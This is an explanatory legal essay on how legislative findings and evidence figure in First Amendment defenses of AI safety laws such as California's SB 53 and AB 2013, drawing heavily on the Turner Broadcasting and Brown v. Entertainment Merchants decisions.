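# Legislative Findings and Evidence in the Court Defense of AI Safety Laws

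## What legislative findings are and when courts look at them

Legislative findings are statements of fact or purpose that a legislature writes into a statute or formally adopts with it. In American statutes, they usually appear near the front, before the definitions and rules, and follow a phrase such as "The Legislature finds and declares." They impose no duties or penalties. Legislators use them to describe a problem and explain why they expect the new rules to help. In California, the findings are often in an opening section of the bill that is not added to the numbered codes. That section is enacted law like the rest of the bill, but someone who looks up the law by its code number can miss it.

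When someone challenges a law as unconstitutional, the judge may look at the findings to see what danger the legislature had in mind and what evidence it had. For most economic regulation the evidence matters little, because courts let legislatures act on a plausible guess. Courts examine a law much more closely if it restricts speech or makes a company speak, and they can strike it down if the legislature had too little evidence.

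Three AI safety measures raise the issue. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to publish safety frameworks that describe how they assess and reduce the risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that New York's RAISE Act imposes similar requirements. Illinois also has a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) summarizes all three states' laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

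AI safety laws aim to prevent harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, describes California's as a law to prevent accidents, cybercrimes and other catastrophic outcomes of AI. But these laws rely largely on publication, so a state defending one in court may have to explain how publishing a document makes a disaster less likely.

### Findings and the two kinds of record

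Findings are short, and most of the material supporting them is elsewhere. The legislative record consists of the hearings, reports, committee analyses and studies that the legislature had before it when it passed the law. The litigation record consists of the declarations, expert reports and other documents that the parties submit to the court after someone sues.

Legislative findings, committee testimony and expert evidence differ mainly in whose position they represent. Both houses vote on findings, so they count as the legislature's own position. A witness at a committee hearing speaks only for herself. An expert in the lawsuit speaks for neither the legislature nor the public, but opposing lawyers can cross-examine her, which they can't do with a finding.

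In a recent California case, a judge refused to treat a bill supporter's words as the state's purpose. AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve topics. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks a law while the case against it continues. The company argued that California's real aim was to address bias in AI systems, and it quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases." According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, xAI relied on the Senate Floor Analysis, a summary that legislative staff prepare before a vote. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) excerpts the decision, in which Judge Jesus Bernal traced the phrase to the California Labor Federation,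 which had argued for the bill. No legislator had said it, and it appears nowhere in the adopted text.

If the legislators had adopted the same phrase as a finding, xAI would have had a much stronger argument, because a wish to change the views that AI models express is about the worst purpose a state can have in a free speech case. Both sides can use findings as evidence, and a careless finding can damage a law's defense more than a careless remark at a hearing.

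Courts also distinguish facts about the world, which lawyers call legislative facts, from facts about the parties, which they call adjudicative facts. Whether AI models can help a novice make a pathogen is a legislative fact, as is whether companies behave more carefully once they have to publish their safety practices. What data xAI trained on, or what compliance would cost it, is an adjudicative fact. Legislative findings concern facts about the world. A legislature can use hearings and staff to study an industry, but it has no special knowledge of what happened inside one company, which a court will determine from ordinary evidence.

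xAI got this wrong in the same case. It claimed that its training datasets were trade secrets, and for that it needed facts about itself. As Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* recounts, Bernal found the pleadings "generalized" and "abstract": the company had offered hypotheticals about the AI industry and had not shown that its own datasets differ from its competitors' in ways that merit protection. He left the claim open for a better showing.

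Facts about a particular party are harder to separate from facts about the world in AI safety than in many other subjects. The result of one developer's test on one model is a fact about that developer, but a legislature may also cite it as evidence of what AI models in general can do. Because only a few companies build frontier models, much of the general evidence will start out as evidence about a company that might sue.

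### Why AI safety laws raise a free speech question

The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and the Supreme Court has long read it to protect people and companies from being forced to speak or to stay silent. An AI safety law can raise First Amendment issues in several ways.

An AI safety law regulates speech most plainly when it compels disclosure, which means imposing a legal duty to publish or report information. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, a government that makes a company publish information about its products regulates the company's speech.

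Limits on releasing a model are harder to categorize. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. If it does protect weights, a rule against releasing a model without a license would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that blocks expression before it reaches anyone. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow such licensing if it has proper procedures. They are less hopeful that courts would let the government classify AI research as secret. To do that, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, which a general finding that AI is dangerous would hardly establish.

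Other rules restrict what a model may produce, such as a ban on instructions for making a nerve agent. The first question about these rules is whether a model's outputs are anyone's speech. Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that they are not, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates through them. In Salib's view, developers neither choose nor predict the words, users ask because they want something they have not already thought, and the AI system has no constitutional rights. Barthold, in *AI + 1A* (2026), answers that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control, much as a newspaper does, when they select training data and set guardrails.

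Both authors have a side in this debate. Salib advises the Center for AI Safety, and Barthold works for TechFreedom, a think tank whose paper opposes most of the currently proposed rules on AI output. But their positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Salib accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in listening to an AI model and in using it as a tool for their own speech, and he would apply intermediate scrutiny or a weaker test to restrictions. Barthold would apply strict scrutiny to most current proposals, though his examples are companion chatbots for minors and professional advice, not help with weapons. They disagree largely about how much justification a state must give for a restriction.

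Courts have given little guidance on whether a language model's output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, a federal trial judge refused to dismiss the claims on First Amendment grounds because the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech. Barthold thinks the ruling is plainly wrong. The parties later settled, and a trial court's order does not bind other courts.

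Much of this doesn't matter for a law like SB 53. A safety framework is a document in which a company describes its own practices, so a duty to publish it compels speech even if Salib is right about model outputs.

### The five tests

A court chooses a test before it weighs the evidence, and the test determines who has to prove what. The choice depends largely on whether the law applies because of what someone says (content-based) or not (content-neutral).

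Rational basis review is the most lenient test and the usual one for economic regulation. A court asks only whether the law could reasonably serve a legitimate purpose, and the challenger must show that it could not. The classic statement is the U.S. Supreme Court's in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). Congress had required cable systems to obtain a local franchise but exempted systems that served only commonly owned buildings and used no public right-of-way. Companies that ran wires from a rooftop dish to separately owned buildings fell outside the exemption. They argued that the distinction based on ownership was irrational, and an appeals court agreed.

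The Supreme Court reversed, relying on reasons Congress might have had. One was that commonly owned systems would tend to be small, and residents who bargain through a single owner may need less protection. Another was that the first operator to put a dish on one building in a block could connect the neighboring buildings for the cost of some cable, undercut any rival and then charge monopoly prices. It didn't matter whether anyone in Congress had actually considered these reasons. The challenger has to negate every conceivable basis for the law, and the legislature may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data."

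Findings therefore add little under rational basis review. If a developer challenged a safety law for covering it but not a slightly smaller rival, the state could probably defend the threshold with a sensible guess. But the law in *Beach* did not infringe a fundamental right such as freedom of speech.

Five weeks before *Beach*, the Court took nearly the opposite view of speculation in *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), a commercial speech case about a Florida rule that barred accountants from soliciting clients in person. It held that a state cannot meet its burden with speculation or conjecture and must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will relieve it to a material degree. *Edenfield* applied the Central Hudson test, the form of intermediate scrutiny for commercial speech, which requires a substantial government interest, a law that directly advances it, and a restriction no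 more extensive than necessary. A legislative finding can identify the interest and the harm, but a court will still look for something to support it.

Intermediate scrutiny in its general form covers content-neutral laws that burden speech. A court asks whether the law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, and the government again has to prove that it does. In *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), a federal appeals court sent two limits on cable companies back to the agency that wrote them, in part because the agency had "not met its burden under the First Amendment." The amount of proof required is moderate. Under *Turner Broadcasting*, the cable litigation that the Supreme Court decided in 1994 and 1997, a legislature needs substantial evidence, meaning enough to support a reasonable inference even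 if other evidence supports the opposite conclusion. Good findings backed by a good legislative record help a state more under this test than under the other four.

Zauderer review, named for a 1985 case on lawyers' advertising, is less demanding. It applies to required commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. The disclosure must reasonably relate to a substantial government interest and must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome. The state carries the burden here too, as the Supreme Court held in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), and the harm must be more than hypothetical. Most disclosure laws that qualify for this test survive it, but states have more trouble showing that it applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disputed the risk, which made the warnings controversial.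 A legislature cannot end a scientific dispute by adopting a finding, and if it candidly records that experts disagree, it may even give the challenger an argument.

Strict scrutiny is the hardest test for a law to pass and the default for content-based laws, including those that require a speaker to say something. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over whether the danger is real and whether a law that restricts less speech could address it. Courts give legislative findings little deference on either point. California lost *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants* (2011) in part because its studies did not prove that violent video games cause harm to minors.

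| Test | Who carries the burden, and how much proof | Role of findings |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis review | The challenger, who must negate every conceivable reason for the law; the state needs no evidence | Slight: a court can supply the reason itself |
| Zauderer review | The state, lightly: a reasonable link to its interest, a harm that is more than hypothetical, no undue burden | Useful for stating the interest; no cure for a real scientific dispute |
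| Central Hudson test | The state: a real harm, a law that directly advances the interest, no excess restriction | Important, if evidence supports them |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The state: substantial evidence for a reasonable inference, and no substantial excess burden on speech | Greatest: courts give the legislature's predictions some deference |
| Strict scrutiny | The state: a compelling interest, proof of an actual problem, narrow tailoring | Limited: the court examines the evidence for itself |

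It can be hard to predict which level of scrutiny a court will apply to a law. In the xAI case, Bernal started from strict scrutiny because Ninth Circuit precedent makes it the default for duties to disclose to the public. He moved down a level because he concluded that AB 2013 probably regulates commercial speech, since the summaries help people compare the AI models on the market. He was inclined to think the disclosures were factual and uncontroversial, which would have fit Zauderer review, but he settled on Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has used Zauderer only against misleading advertising. He found it too early to say whether the summaries have to disclose more than California's interest requires. He denied the injunction, but wrote that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" as the case develops.

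That sequence is difficult for a state with little evidence. Companies tend to ask for an injunction as soon as a law takes effect, before either side has built much of a litigation record. If the First Amendment puts the burden of proof on the government at trial, the government generally bears it at this early stage too. The state's lawyers may have little to rely on beyond the findings and the legislative record.

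The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). If the court defines commercial speech narrowly, SB 53 could face strict scrutiny in a future challenge. Safety frameworks are arguably more likely to face it than training-data summaries, because a company describing how it assesses catastrophic risk has to make judgments as well as report facts.

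## How Turner Broadcasting set the terms of deference

Courts sometimes defer to a legislature's predictions in free speech cases, a practice that comes from a dispute over cable television. In October 1992 Congress passed the Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act over a presidential veto. Its "must-carry" rules made cable companies carry local broadcast stations, which people with an antenna could watch for free. A cable system with more than 12 channels and more than 300 subscribers had to set aside up to a third of its channels for local commercial stations that asked to be carried. Similar rules covered public stations.

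Congress held three years of hearings before passing the Act, and it wrote its conclusions into the Act as 21 numbered findings. The U.S. Supreme Court summarized them in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994). Congress found that more than 60 percent of households with televisions subscribed to cable, and that most cable operators had a local monopoly because franchise rules and the cost of building a second network kept competitors out. An operator could therefore drop a broadcast station or move it to a worse channel, and most subscribers had no working antenna to receive it. Operators also had a motive to do so because they competed with broadcasters for advertising and often had a stake in cable channels that they would rather show. Congress concluded that without must-carry, operators would probably drop more stations, and that "the economic viability of free local broadcast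 television" would be "seriously jeopardized."

Most of these findings describe the market in 1992, and a skeptic could check them. The last two are predictive judgments, and most of the dispute over evidence was about them.

### Why the rules counted as content-neutral

Cable operators and cable channels sued soon after the Act became law. They argued that must-carry was content-based, and they drew some of their best evidence from the findings. Congress had called broadcast television a source of local news and public affairs programs "critical to an informed electorate" and had noted the educational programs on public stations. The challengers argued that this showed Congress wanted viewers to see more of a certain kind of program.

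Five justices disagreed, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court that the rules helped every full-power local station that asked for carriage, whatever it broadcast, and that a cable operator could not reduce its obligations by changing its own programs. He read what he called "unusually detailed statutory findings" as a whole and concluded that Congress mainly wanted to preserve free television for the 40 percent of Americans without cable. In his view, the remarks about local news meant only that Congress thought broadcasting was worth saving.

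The other four justices did not join this part of the opinion, so a single vote kept the law out of strict scrutiny. The level of scrutiny also affected how much the Court deferred to the legislature on the evidence. When California later invoked *Turner* to defend its content-based law on violent video games, the Court refused to give the state the same deference.

### The test, and why the first record failed it

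Must-carry therefore faced intermediate scrutiny. The Court accepted that the government had important interests in preserving free local television, in giving the public many sources of information and in promoting fair competition. But Kennedy, now writing for only four justices, held that an interest can be important in the abstract without the law doing anything to advance it. The government had to get through three steps:

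1. The harm has to be "real, not merely conjectural," and the law has to relieve it in a direct and material way.
2. If the harm is partly a prediction, a court gives the legislature substantial deference, but it checks that the legislature drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence.
3. The law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

For must-carry, the first two steps depended on two factual claims. One was that cable systems would refuse to carry significant numbers of stations unless the law required them to. The other was that the stations they refused would then "deteriorate to a substantial degree or fail altogether."

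The government had not yet proved either. In her dissent from the later decision in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, O'Connor (1997) recalls one of the gaps. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and cable, had sponsored a 1988 survey that counted the stations cable systems had refused to carry, but it did not show when the refusals happened or whether the systems later restored the stations. The four justices had also found no evidence that stations had gone bankrupt, given up their licenses or lost serious revenue because a cable company dropped them. They also had too little information about how much must-carry would burden cable operators and cable channels.

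The Court sent the case back for more fact-finding. Justice John Paul Stevens would have upheld the law on the existing record, but he voted to send the case back because otherwise no outcome would have had five votes. Although *Turner* is famous for its deference, three years of hearings and 21 findings were not enough for the government to win without a trial when the justices first applied the test.

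### How the findings fixed the interest

The trial court, a panel of three judges, spent another 18 months gathering evidence and compiled a record of tens of thousands of pages. The record included the hearing materials, expert reports, sworn declarations and documents from inside the cable industry. The panel again ruled for the government, with one judge dissenting. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that ruling by five votes to four in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1997).

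Before weighing the evidence, the Court had to decide what harm it needed to show. Both sides had changed their account of the harm since 1994. The government now said that losing even a few stations was critically important, which would be easy to prove. The cable companies said that Congress's interest in broadcasting applied only if the whole industry would fail, which would be nearly impossible to prove, and that Congress could legitimately protect only a minimum of broadcast service.

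Kennedy rejected both accounts because neither matched what Congress had written. The findings described a "marked shift in market share" from broadcasting to cable and a serious danger to local television as a business, so Congress was concerned with more than the loss of a few stations. But it had not predicted a total collapse, since it also found that broadcast programs were still the most popular ones on cable. And it would hardly have reserved up to a third of a cable system's channels just to save a bare minimum of stations. The government therefore had to show only that significant numbers of stations would lose carriage and suffer badly as a result.

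The findings bound the government as well as its opponents, holding it to its original claim. If a state's AI law names mass casualties as the harm, the state may not be able to defend the law in court by citing a smaller harm for which it has better evidence.

### Two reasons for deferring

The 1997 opinion gives two reasons for deferring to Congress. The first is that Congress is "far better equipped than the judiciary" to collect and evaluate large amounts of data. Kennedy thought this mattered especially for complex regulation of industries undergoing rapid economic and technological change. Courts defer to expert agencies for a similar reason.

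The second reason for deference, which does not depend on expertise, is that the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate. National policy depends on predictions about what will happen with and without a law, so a judge who replaced Congress's predictions with her own would be taking over part of that power.

These two reasons for deference do not always apply together. A legislature that held no hearings can hardly claim to have evaluated the data better than a court could, but it still has the power to legislate. *Turner* was about Congress and "nationwide regulatory policy," and it left open how far either reason applies to a state legislature.

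Courts defer to Congress more than to an agency because they defer to its authority as well as its expertise. The Supreme Court said that Congress does not have to compile the kind of record that an agency or a trial court would. The justices also asked only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Kennedy wrote that the Court "need not put our imprimatur on Congress' economic theory" to uphold the law. This standard is also why the government could win without a trial. Only four justices had signed the passage about reasonable inferences and substantial evidence in 1994, but a majority adopted it in 1997.

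### What the evidence was

The market-share figures, which mostly came from the hearings, bore on whether cable companies had the power to hurt broadcasters. Cable served at least 60 percent of households in 1992, and a witness projected that it would pass 70 percent. Only one percent of communities had more than one cable system. The ten largest cable companies' share of subscribers rose from just under 42 percent in 1985 to nearly 54 percent in 1989.

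The best evidence of cable operators' motives came from the industry itself. The hearing record included a cable executive's remark that "our job is to promote cable television, not broadcast television." After the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower court, the law's defenders produced a memo telling all of one cable company's systems to launch Starz, a channel with ties to the company. The memo relayed an instruction from headquarters that "if you don't have free channels . . . make one free." Internal industry studies also concluded that a broadcaster could not afford to be off cable for long. Legislators will seldom see documents like these at a hearing unless a company volunteers them or the legislature subpoenas them, but a party to a lawsuit can demand them. Litigants could obtain AI developers' internal risk assessments in the same way.

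The new record also contained much more evidence about the stations. By one expert's count, cable systems had dropped 1,261 stations for at least a year by the time the Act passed, in a total of 7,945 incidents. One of the cable companies' own experts found that the typical system left out 19 to 31 percent of local stations in 1992, compared with an estimate of about 11 percent for 1989. Dozens of broadcasters had told Congress and the FCC about bankruptcies, cutbacks and lost revenue.

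Many of these witnesses had money at stake. Several who testified about cable companies' motives spoke for groups that later helped defend the law in court. O'Connor thought judges should treat their testimony with some skepticism. Kennedy replied that legislatures normally hear from the people a law will affect most. The cable industry had sent its own witnesses, including Ted Turner. Congress had heard both sides for years, and the Constitution gives it the job of weighing conflicting evidence.

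Kennedy also pointed out that much of the broadcasters' testimony cited independent sources and information that others could verify. Legislators drafting AI safety laws would be wise to ask their witnesses for the same kind of support, since many of the people who know the technology best work for the companies those laws would regulate.

The cable companies had good evidence too. No must-carry rules were in force for several years before the Act, because an appeals court had struck down the FCC's earlier versions. In that period only 31 broadcast stations went off the air, one of them after a tornado destroyed its transmitter, and 263 new stations started. The average cable system voluntarily carried stations that accounted for about 97 percent of ratings in homes without cable.

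Kennedy conceded that this could have supported the opposite conclusion. But the growth in broadcasting had slowed from 4.5 percent in 1986 to 1.7 percent by 1992, and more stations had begun to fail. Broadcasters' advertising revenue fell by 11 percent in real terms between 1986 and 1991, while cable's nearly doubled. A recession might have caused some of this, but the Supreme Court left it to Congress to choose the better explanation. Congress also did not have to wait for the full harm to occur. The Court again relied on *Turner*'s treatment of predictions in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

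### How much speech the rules displaced

By 1997 the government also had detailed figures on how much speech the must-carry rules burdened. Cable operators had met their obligations with unused channels 87 percent of the time. Of the 11,628 cable systems nationwide, 94.5 percent had dropped no programming, and the rest had dropped an average of 1.22 services each. Broadcasters had gained 5,880 channels, or about 1.2 percent of the country's roughly 500,000 cable channels.

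The cable companies mostly accepted these figures but argued that the averages hid the crowding on some systems. They said that half of all systems, serving two thirds of subscribers, had no spare capacity.

Kennedy measured the law's burden by the 5,880 channels, because operators already carried the other broadcast stations by choice. He used the same number as a rough measure of the benefit, because the cable companies conceded they would drop most of the added stations if they could. Since the burden matched the benefit, he concluded that the law was narrowly tailored.

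The Court then considered the cable companies' proposed alternatives. One was a switch that would let viewers change between cable and an antenna. A 1991 survey found that only 11.7 percent of cable-connected sets had both the switch and an antenna, and only 38 percent of households with the switch had ever used it. The cable industry's trade association had once called the switch unworkable. Another alternative was a narrower set of carriage rules, but only 14 percent of the added stations would have qualified. The Court added that a content-neutral law does not fail just because some alternative is marginally less intrusive.

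The government could produce these figures only because the must-carry rules were in force during the lawsuit. If a court blocks an AI safety law before companies have to comply, the state will have only estimates.

### Breyer's narrower vote

Justice Stephen Breyer supplied the fifth vote but declined to rely on the argument that must-carry protected fair competition, so only four justices accepted the evidence of market power as proof that cable companies would compete unfairly. Breyer did agree that a cable system is a bottleneck that controls what viewers can choose, whether or not the company abuses its position.

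Breyer was also more open than Kennedy about the burden on speech. Must-carry "extracts a serious First Amendment price," he wrote, because it interferes with operators' choices, keeps some cable channels from finding an audience and denies some viewers the programs they would have preferred. But he recognized that people without cable had a First Amendment interest in hearing many voices. He asked whether significantly less restrictive options existed and whether the law struck a reasonable balance between the speech it restricted and the speech it supported. He thought Congress could reasonably conclude that must-carry would help viewers without cable more than it would hurt cable subscribers, who already had a wide and growing choice.

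A state might use this reasoning to defend a law that makes developers publish safety frameworks, because publication gives the public more information. The reasoning would be harder to apply to a law that stops a developer from releasing a model.

### Whether the deference was too generous

In a dissent that Justices Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined, O'Connor started from the view that must-carry had always been content-based. She thought the government's own arguments now proved it, because its lawyers had defended the law as a way to keep "diverse" and "quality" programs on the air, such as those of a Spanish-language station.

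But O'Connor also argued that the law failed intermediate scrutiny, and this part of the dissent is the better test of *Turner*'s deference. She agreed that courts owe deference to Congress's predictions and its evaluation of complex economic questions. She objected that the majority had counted dropped stations without asking how many other stations each local market had, or whether people without cable watched the dropped ones. A 1991 study by Federal Trade Commission staff had found that most of the stations left off cable were distant ones that duplicated a network's programs or "local stations that few viewers watch." According to the cable companies' expert, 499 of 504 local television markets had at least as many commercial stations in 1992 as in 1987.

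Kennedy answered that demanding such detail would be an "improper burden" on Congress. That seems fair for the market-by-market figures. No legislature could gather that much detail for every law it passes, and slowing growth and falling advertising revenue gave Congress a reasonable basis for expecting trouble.

His answer is weaker on whether the law worked. O'Connor cited data from the law's own defenders showing that, weighted by the number of subscribers affected, about two thirds of the carriage that cable systems had dropped as of mid-1992 was still not restored in mid-1994, 19 months after the must-carry rules took effect. If must-carry did not reverse the decisions that Congress had cited as the harm, it's hard to see how it relieved that harm in a direct and material way. The majority replied that Congress should not have to supply the detail, which is not an adequate answer.

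She was also right that Kennedy's argument about tailoring is circular. If every added channel counts as both a burden and a benefit, the two will always match, and a rule that imposed ten times the burden would pass just as easily. The evidence about unused capacity is a much better reason to think the burden was small.

O'Connor also objected that nearly all the evidence of technical problems with the antenna switch was about six years older than the Act. She wrote that deference on fast-changing technology does not extend to judgments based on "unquestionably outdated information." In *Turner*, the 1991 survey showing how few people used the switch partly answers her objection. Challengers of AI laws could raise the same objection against a state that relies on tests of old models, and the state could have more trouble answering it, since newer models can make a result obsolete within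 months.

The dissent's case against how the majority applied the standard is stronger than its case against the standard itself. O'Connor argued that must-carry should fail even under the Court's own test. In her view, the majority assumed too quickly that the remedy fit the harm, and it let the government win without a trial even though the two sides disagreed about basic facts. For example, one ABC affiliate had told Congress that losing cable carriage hurt it, while Time Warner claimed that the station's net revenue rose by $3.8 million between 1986 and 1992. Thomas Penfield Jackson, one of the two trial judges who ruled for the government, would have preferred a trial.

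## Why the evidence failed in Brown v. Entertainment Merchants

In 2010 California asked the Supreme Court for the kind of deference Congress had received in *Turner*. The state was defending a 2005 law, Assembly Bill 1179, that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and required an "18" label on the packaging. A violation carried a civil fine of up to $1,000. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still give a child any game.

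The law covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also met three conditions. A reasonable person would find that it appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors," it was patently offensive by community standards of what is suitable for minors, and it lacked serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them.

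Groups representing the video game and software industries sued before the state could enforce the law, and two lower courts sided with them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down by a vote of seven to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for five of the seven, rejecting the state's evidence and the way legislators had drawn the law. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts voted to strike it down only because its definition of a violent game was too vague.

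### Why the law faced strict scrutiny

California's legislators had adapted their three conditions from the Court's obscenity test, hoping to avoid a First Amendment problem. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court had upheld a ban on selling magazines with nude pictures to minors. It treated the magazines as obscene for children and therefore outside the First Amendment, so New York needed only a rational basis for thinking them harmful. As Smith and Fallow (2011) recall in *High Court's Brown v. EMA Message*, that required little evidence. The studies in *Ginsberg* all concluded that a causal link had been neither demonstrated nor disproved.

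Scalia refused to extend *Ginsberg* to violence because obscenity covers only sexual conduct. A year earlier, in a case about videos of animal cruelty, the Court had held that a legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech by deciding that the speech does more harm than good. The legislature would need to show a long tradition of restricting that speech, and Scalia found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children. He noted that children read the Grimm brothers' *Snow White*, in which the wicked queen has to dance in red-hot slippers until she dies.

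Because the law restricted protected speech based on its content, the Court applied strict scrutiny. California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was actually necessary to solve it. The state's studies would almost certainly have been enough under the test in *Ginsberg*.

### What the studies failed to prove

California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that it did not need to because *Turner* lets a legislature make a predictive judgment when the studies conflict. Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. California's burden was much higher, and because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

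Evidence that could support either conclusion was enough for Congress to win in *Turner*, but the state lost in *Brown* because its evidence was inconclusive.

The Court then examined the studies, which came mainly from the psychologist Craig Anderson and a few colleagues. It cited seven earlier cases about video game laws and said that every court to consider this research had rejected it. Scalia adopted the lower court's criticism that nearly all the research showed correlation, not causation, and that most of the studies had admitted flaws in their methods. Violent games and aggression could be correlated because aggressive children choose violent games, or because something else, such as a violent home, leads to both.

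This criticism does not fit all of the research. In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer cited laboratory experiments that randomly assigned people to play a violent or a nonviolent game and found more signs of aggression in those who played the violent one. Random assignment is the standard way to separate cause from correlation, since it makes the two groups alike in other respects. He also cited four studies that followed young people over time and found that more exposure to violent games led to more aggression. Such studies help show whether the exposure or the aggression came first, though they cannot exclude every other explanation.

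Scalia's better argument was that the studies, at best, connected violent entertainment with "minuscule real-world effects," such as children feeling more aggressive or making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." Scalia wrote that common sense might have predicted this result and that preventing it was not a compelling interest. Even proof that a game affects how children complete a word would not show that it makes them hurt anyone.

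A state that relies on tests of AI models could face a similar objection, because a model's score on questions about pathogens is also a proxy for the harm the state fears.

The Court's last criticism of the studies relied on Anderson's testimony in a similar lawsuit. He had admitted that the effects of violent games and violent television were "about the same" size, and that researchers found the same effects when children watched Bugs Bunny or Road Runner cartoons, looked at a picture of a gun, or played *Sonic the Hedgehog*, which the industry rates as suitable for everyone. Even if the effects were real, the research gave California little reason to single out violent video games.

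Better studies could, in principle, have fixed all of these failures. California would have needed research that measured serious aggression, ruled out other causes, and found that violent games did substantially more harm than other media. Alito doubted that anyone could realistically produce such evidence. Scalia did not say how much evidence would have been enough, but he wrote that proof of causation "would at least be a beginning."

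### Where the law itself failed

The admissions about cartoons also weakened the argument that the law was narrowly tailored. California had not restricted cartoons, games for young children or pictures of guns, so the Court called the law "wildly underinclusive," meaning that it left out much of what would cause the same harm. Scalia thought this gap alone was enough to defeat the law. Rational basis review allows legislatures to deal with one part of a problem at a time, as they often do, but under strict scrutiny a large gap makes a court suspect that the government's stated purpose is a pretext for acting against a speaker or message it dislikes.

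Evidence that games were much more harmful than television could have closed that gap, but only a change in the law could have answered the objection to its exemption for relatives. The law let children have what Scalia sarcastically called "dangerous, mind-altering material" as long as one parent, aunt or uncle approved, and it did not require anyone to check the relationship. He wrote that this made the dispute over whether games differ from other media irrelevant.

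Breyer reasonably replied that California was trying both to protect children and to support parents, and that a default rule parents can override serves both purposes. But the majority considered the two purposes separately and found that the law failed on both. It covered too little for a law meant to protect children and too much for one meant to help parents, because some of the children it kept from buying games had parents who did not mind.

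The Court also doubted that parents needed the law's help. The industry already rated games by age, and stores were supposed to sell M-rated games (for players 17 and older) to minors only with a parent's consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had reported in 2009 that game companies did better than the film and music industries at keeping mature-rated products from children. About 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy M-rated games, but Scalia wrote that the state has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress.

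California had good evidence of a gap in the voluntary rating system when it was writing the law, but the gap had narrowed considerably by the time the Court ruled. Alito cited a 2004 FTC report that 69 percent of unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 could buy M-rated games. He added that the industry had adopted its ratings under threat of federal regulation, and that the Court's decision might remove that threat. AI developers also publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so a state that requires them would need evidence of what the voluntary ones leave out, and it might have to keep that evidence current through years of litigation.

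Since the Court considered the underinclusiveness fatal by itself, even conclusive proof that violent games harm children would probably not have saved this statute.

### Alito's caution and Breyer's list of studies

Alito agreed that the law was invalid but objected to the Court's confidence. He wrote that judges should make every effort to understand a new technology before deciding it resembles an older one, and should not "hastily dismiss the judgment of legislators," who may be better placed to assess it. Scalia had compared games with choose-your-own-adventure books, but Alito described games with lifelike graphics that players controlled with their own movements. He expected future games to let players feel what a character feels.

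Scalia answered Alito that the studies were about this new technology and still did not establish the harm with the certainty that strict scrutiny requires. Alito had also said he was not sure whether games differ from other media in a way that matters under the Constitution. Scalia thought this admission settled the case, because the state had the burden of proof and so loses if the judge remains unsure. That conclusion follows from the burden of proof, but it does not fully answer Alito, because if evidence about a technology takes years to accumulate, the same rule will defeat most early laws whether or not the danger is real.

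Breyer would have upheld the law. He applied strict scrutiny, but less mechanically, weighing the harm to speech against the law's benefits. He considered the burden modest because any child with a willing parent could still get the games. He conceded that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise to say who was right about the science, so he relied on professional associations that had reviewed the research. In 2000 six of them, including the American Medical Association, issued a joint statement that more than 1,000 studies pointed "overwhelmingly" to a causal connection between media violence and aggression in some children. The statement covered all media and described the research on games as preliminary. The American Psychological Association adopted a resolution specifically about violent games in 2005.

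With help from the Supreme Court's library, Breyer also searched academic databases for peer-reviewed articles on violent games and psychological harm. He listed the articles in two appendices, one for those that supported the hypothesis of harm and one for those that did not. Many, but not all, of the articles had been available to the legislature or the parties. The four longitudinal studies he cited in his opinion date from 2008 and 2009, so legislators could not have read them when they passed the law.

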